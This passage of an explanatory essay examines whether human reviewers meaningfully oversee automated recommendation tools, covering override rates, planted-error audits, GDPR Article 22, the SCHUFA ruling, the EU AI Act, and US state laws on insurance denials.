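Rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting one. Officials have to explain a rejection, but they can accept a recommendation without explanation by clicking one button and confirming that other Home Office systems are up to date, according to training manuals described by Asian Lite (2024). The Home Office declined to comment on whether this favours acceptance, but said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and has to weigh it on its merits.

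The experiment on emissions figures described earlier suggests that the extra step will reduce rejections somewhat. But these accounts give no error rate or override rate for IPIC, so the evidence is better suited to criticizing its design than to drawing conclusions about its decisions.

Privacy International, a campaign group, made that complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept the output of IPIC and a second tool with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may therefore legally count as fully automated. The group's account of the complaint records no outcome.

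### What a low override rate can mean

A low override rate is as ambiguous as the high agreement rate between Canadian officers and their triage tool, since accurate software and inattentive reviewers can both produce it. The override rate is

(1 − *a*) × *s* + *a* × *f*,

where *a* is the share of pre-filled answers that are right, *s* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of right answers that reviewers wrongly change. Many combinations give the same result. The table shows four ways for reviewers to change 20 of 2,000 pre-filled answers, an override rate of 1%.

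| Wrong pre-filled answers | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers changed | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| 200 | 0 | 20 | 220 |

A manager who sets a target for overrides will make this worse, because reviewers can meet it by changing answers at random.

Planting errors is the quickest way to tell attentive reviewers from inattentive ones. Suppose an office plants 20 files with wrong pre-filled answers and counts how many the reviewers correct. If reviewers catch 60% of errors on average, they have a 98% chance of correcting at least eight. If they catch 10%, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. Twenty files are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely, as the section on audit samples explained, but they are enough to show when reviewers are catching very few errors. A test at Cigna would need to plant claims whose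 codes don't match but whose patient files justify the treatment.

Planted errors wouldn't have exposed the problem in Michigan if the person planting them had trusted the logic trees. Independent review is better at finding mistakes in the rules, provided the second reviewer works from the evidence and isn't bound by the same flow chart. An expert who independently decided 100 of the cases that reviewers had confirmed would find about nine wrong decisions in the table's third row and none in its first.

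Time per case is the easiest evidence to get, since most software already records it. A time of 1.2 seconds rules out a real review if the reviewer was supposed to read a medical file, but a longer time doesn't prove that one took place, because a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it. The right minimum also depends on the task. The German radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a low-risk mammogram. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is more informative than the time alone.

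Offices can also compare reviewers if they assign files at random. If one reviewer changes 8% of the answers and another changes 0.5%, the quality of the software can't explain the gap, since both saw the same mix of files. The gap doesn't show which reviewer is right, but the office can use it to decide which reviewers to test first with planted files.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, usually including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

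The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could avoid it by having someone click a button. To prevent this, guidelines from European data-protection authorities require the human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Cigna's doctors, as ProPublica described them, would fail this test because they saw no patient files. Michigan's staff would also fail because they lacked the authority to depart from the logic trees.

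The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

This makes a low override rate matter in law, even though it is an ambiguous measure of accuracy. A bank that follows a score in 99% of cases draws on it just as strongly whether the score predicts well or badly. This is a sensible reading of a law about who decides, but it doesn't take the software's accuracy into account. The ruling leaves open how much independent checking would make the decision the bank's own.

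Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. It also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. A developer might try to satisfy the automation bias requirement with an on-screen warning, although general warnings have worked poorly in experiments.

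These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include credit scoring, public benefits and visa applications. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act would probably not apply to a European version of the three systems described above. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which seems to describe all three. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so it gives stronger protection when a system is rule-based.

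American states have concentrated on health insurance. California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, a newer law, SB 1120, has also forbidden AI, algorithms and other software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, though software may still approve it. The law requires the clinician to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Texas bars automated systems from making such refusals even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

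The state laws allow automatic approvals for much the same reasons that Canada's immigration department does. German data-protection law similarly lets insurers decide automatically when they grant the customer's request. But the state laws have a large gap because many American employers fund their own health plans, which a federal law on employee benefits, ERISA, largely shields from state insurance rules. That is partly why the promise in Cigna's plan documents matters so much in the California case.

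### Confirming a pre-filled refusal with one click

If a reviewer confirms a pre-filled refusal after two seconds without opening the file, the decision is very likely solely automated under the GDPR. It would also break SB 1120, because the clinician hasn't considered the patient's history. The California judge reached a similar conclusion about the older rule, assuming the allegations were true.

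A reviewer who spends four minutes on the medical history and then makes the same click would satisfy the California rule and probably the European guidelines, so the number of clicks can't be the test. However, this reviewer would have seen the proposed refusal first and might have read the history looking for reasons to agree. None of these laws clearly requires the reviewer to decide before seeing the software's answer. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement comes closest, but a medical director could probably meet it after seeing a recommendation.

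The hardest case is a reviewer who spends 40 seconds reading the software's summary of the file. Some human thought has gone into the decision, but the reviewer saw only the facts that the software included. If the summary leaves out the symptom that justified the treatment, even an attentive reviewer can't correct the mistake. The guidelines refer to all the relevant data, which suggests that reading a summary isn't enough. A sensible office would require reviewers to open the original documents before the software lets them confirm a refusal, and would plant errors to check whether they read them.

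### A risk tier that makes people wait for months

A risk tier can also harm people without refusing anyone, by making them wait. Suppose the office in the running example sends 2,000 cases a month to reviewers who can finish only 1,800. The queue grows by 200 cases a month, so after a year it holds 2,400 and a new applicant waits about 40 days. After four years the wait is more than five months. Applicants in the low-risk tier still get their answer the same day. Software alone determines who has to wait, even though a person decides every case in the queue, perhaps very carefully.

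Under the GDPR, the question is whether assigning someone to the slow tier counts as a decision with a significant effect. The SCHUFA ruling supports a broad view of what a decision is, since it counted a score on its own as one. Five months without a disability payment is surely significant, while an extra week's wait for a tourist visa probably isn't. The Home Office can argue that IPIC only suggests which case to look at next, but that argument weakens as the consequences of being first or last in line become more serious.

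The AI Act has an exemption for systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, which an office might claim for a sorting tool. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate them, as a risk score usually does. Article 14 would therefore apply to many risk tiers assigned by machine learning in visa or benefit offices, but it covers oversight of the system and doesn't limit how long applicants wait.

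SB 1120 forbids software to "delay" care on grounds of medical necessity. A literal reading could ban risk routing, because every case sent to a person takes longer than an automatic approval. A more workable reading would allow the time an ordinary review takes. California also sets deadlines for insurers, generally five business days for a routine request made before or during treatment. A deadline addresses delay better than a rule about human involvement does, because an applicant can check whether it was met without knowing anything about the software.

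Where no deadline applies, an office can measure how often the slow tier delays people who would be approved anyway. Each month, it could pick 50 random cases entering the slow queue and have reviewers decide them immediately, without telling the reviewers which tier the cases came from. If the reviewers approve 45 of them, most people in that queue are waiting months for an approval they could have had in days.
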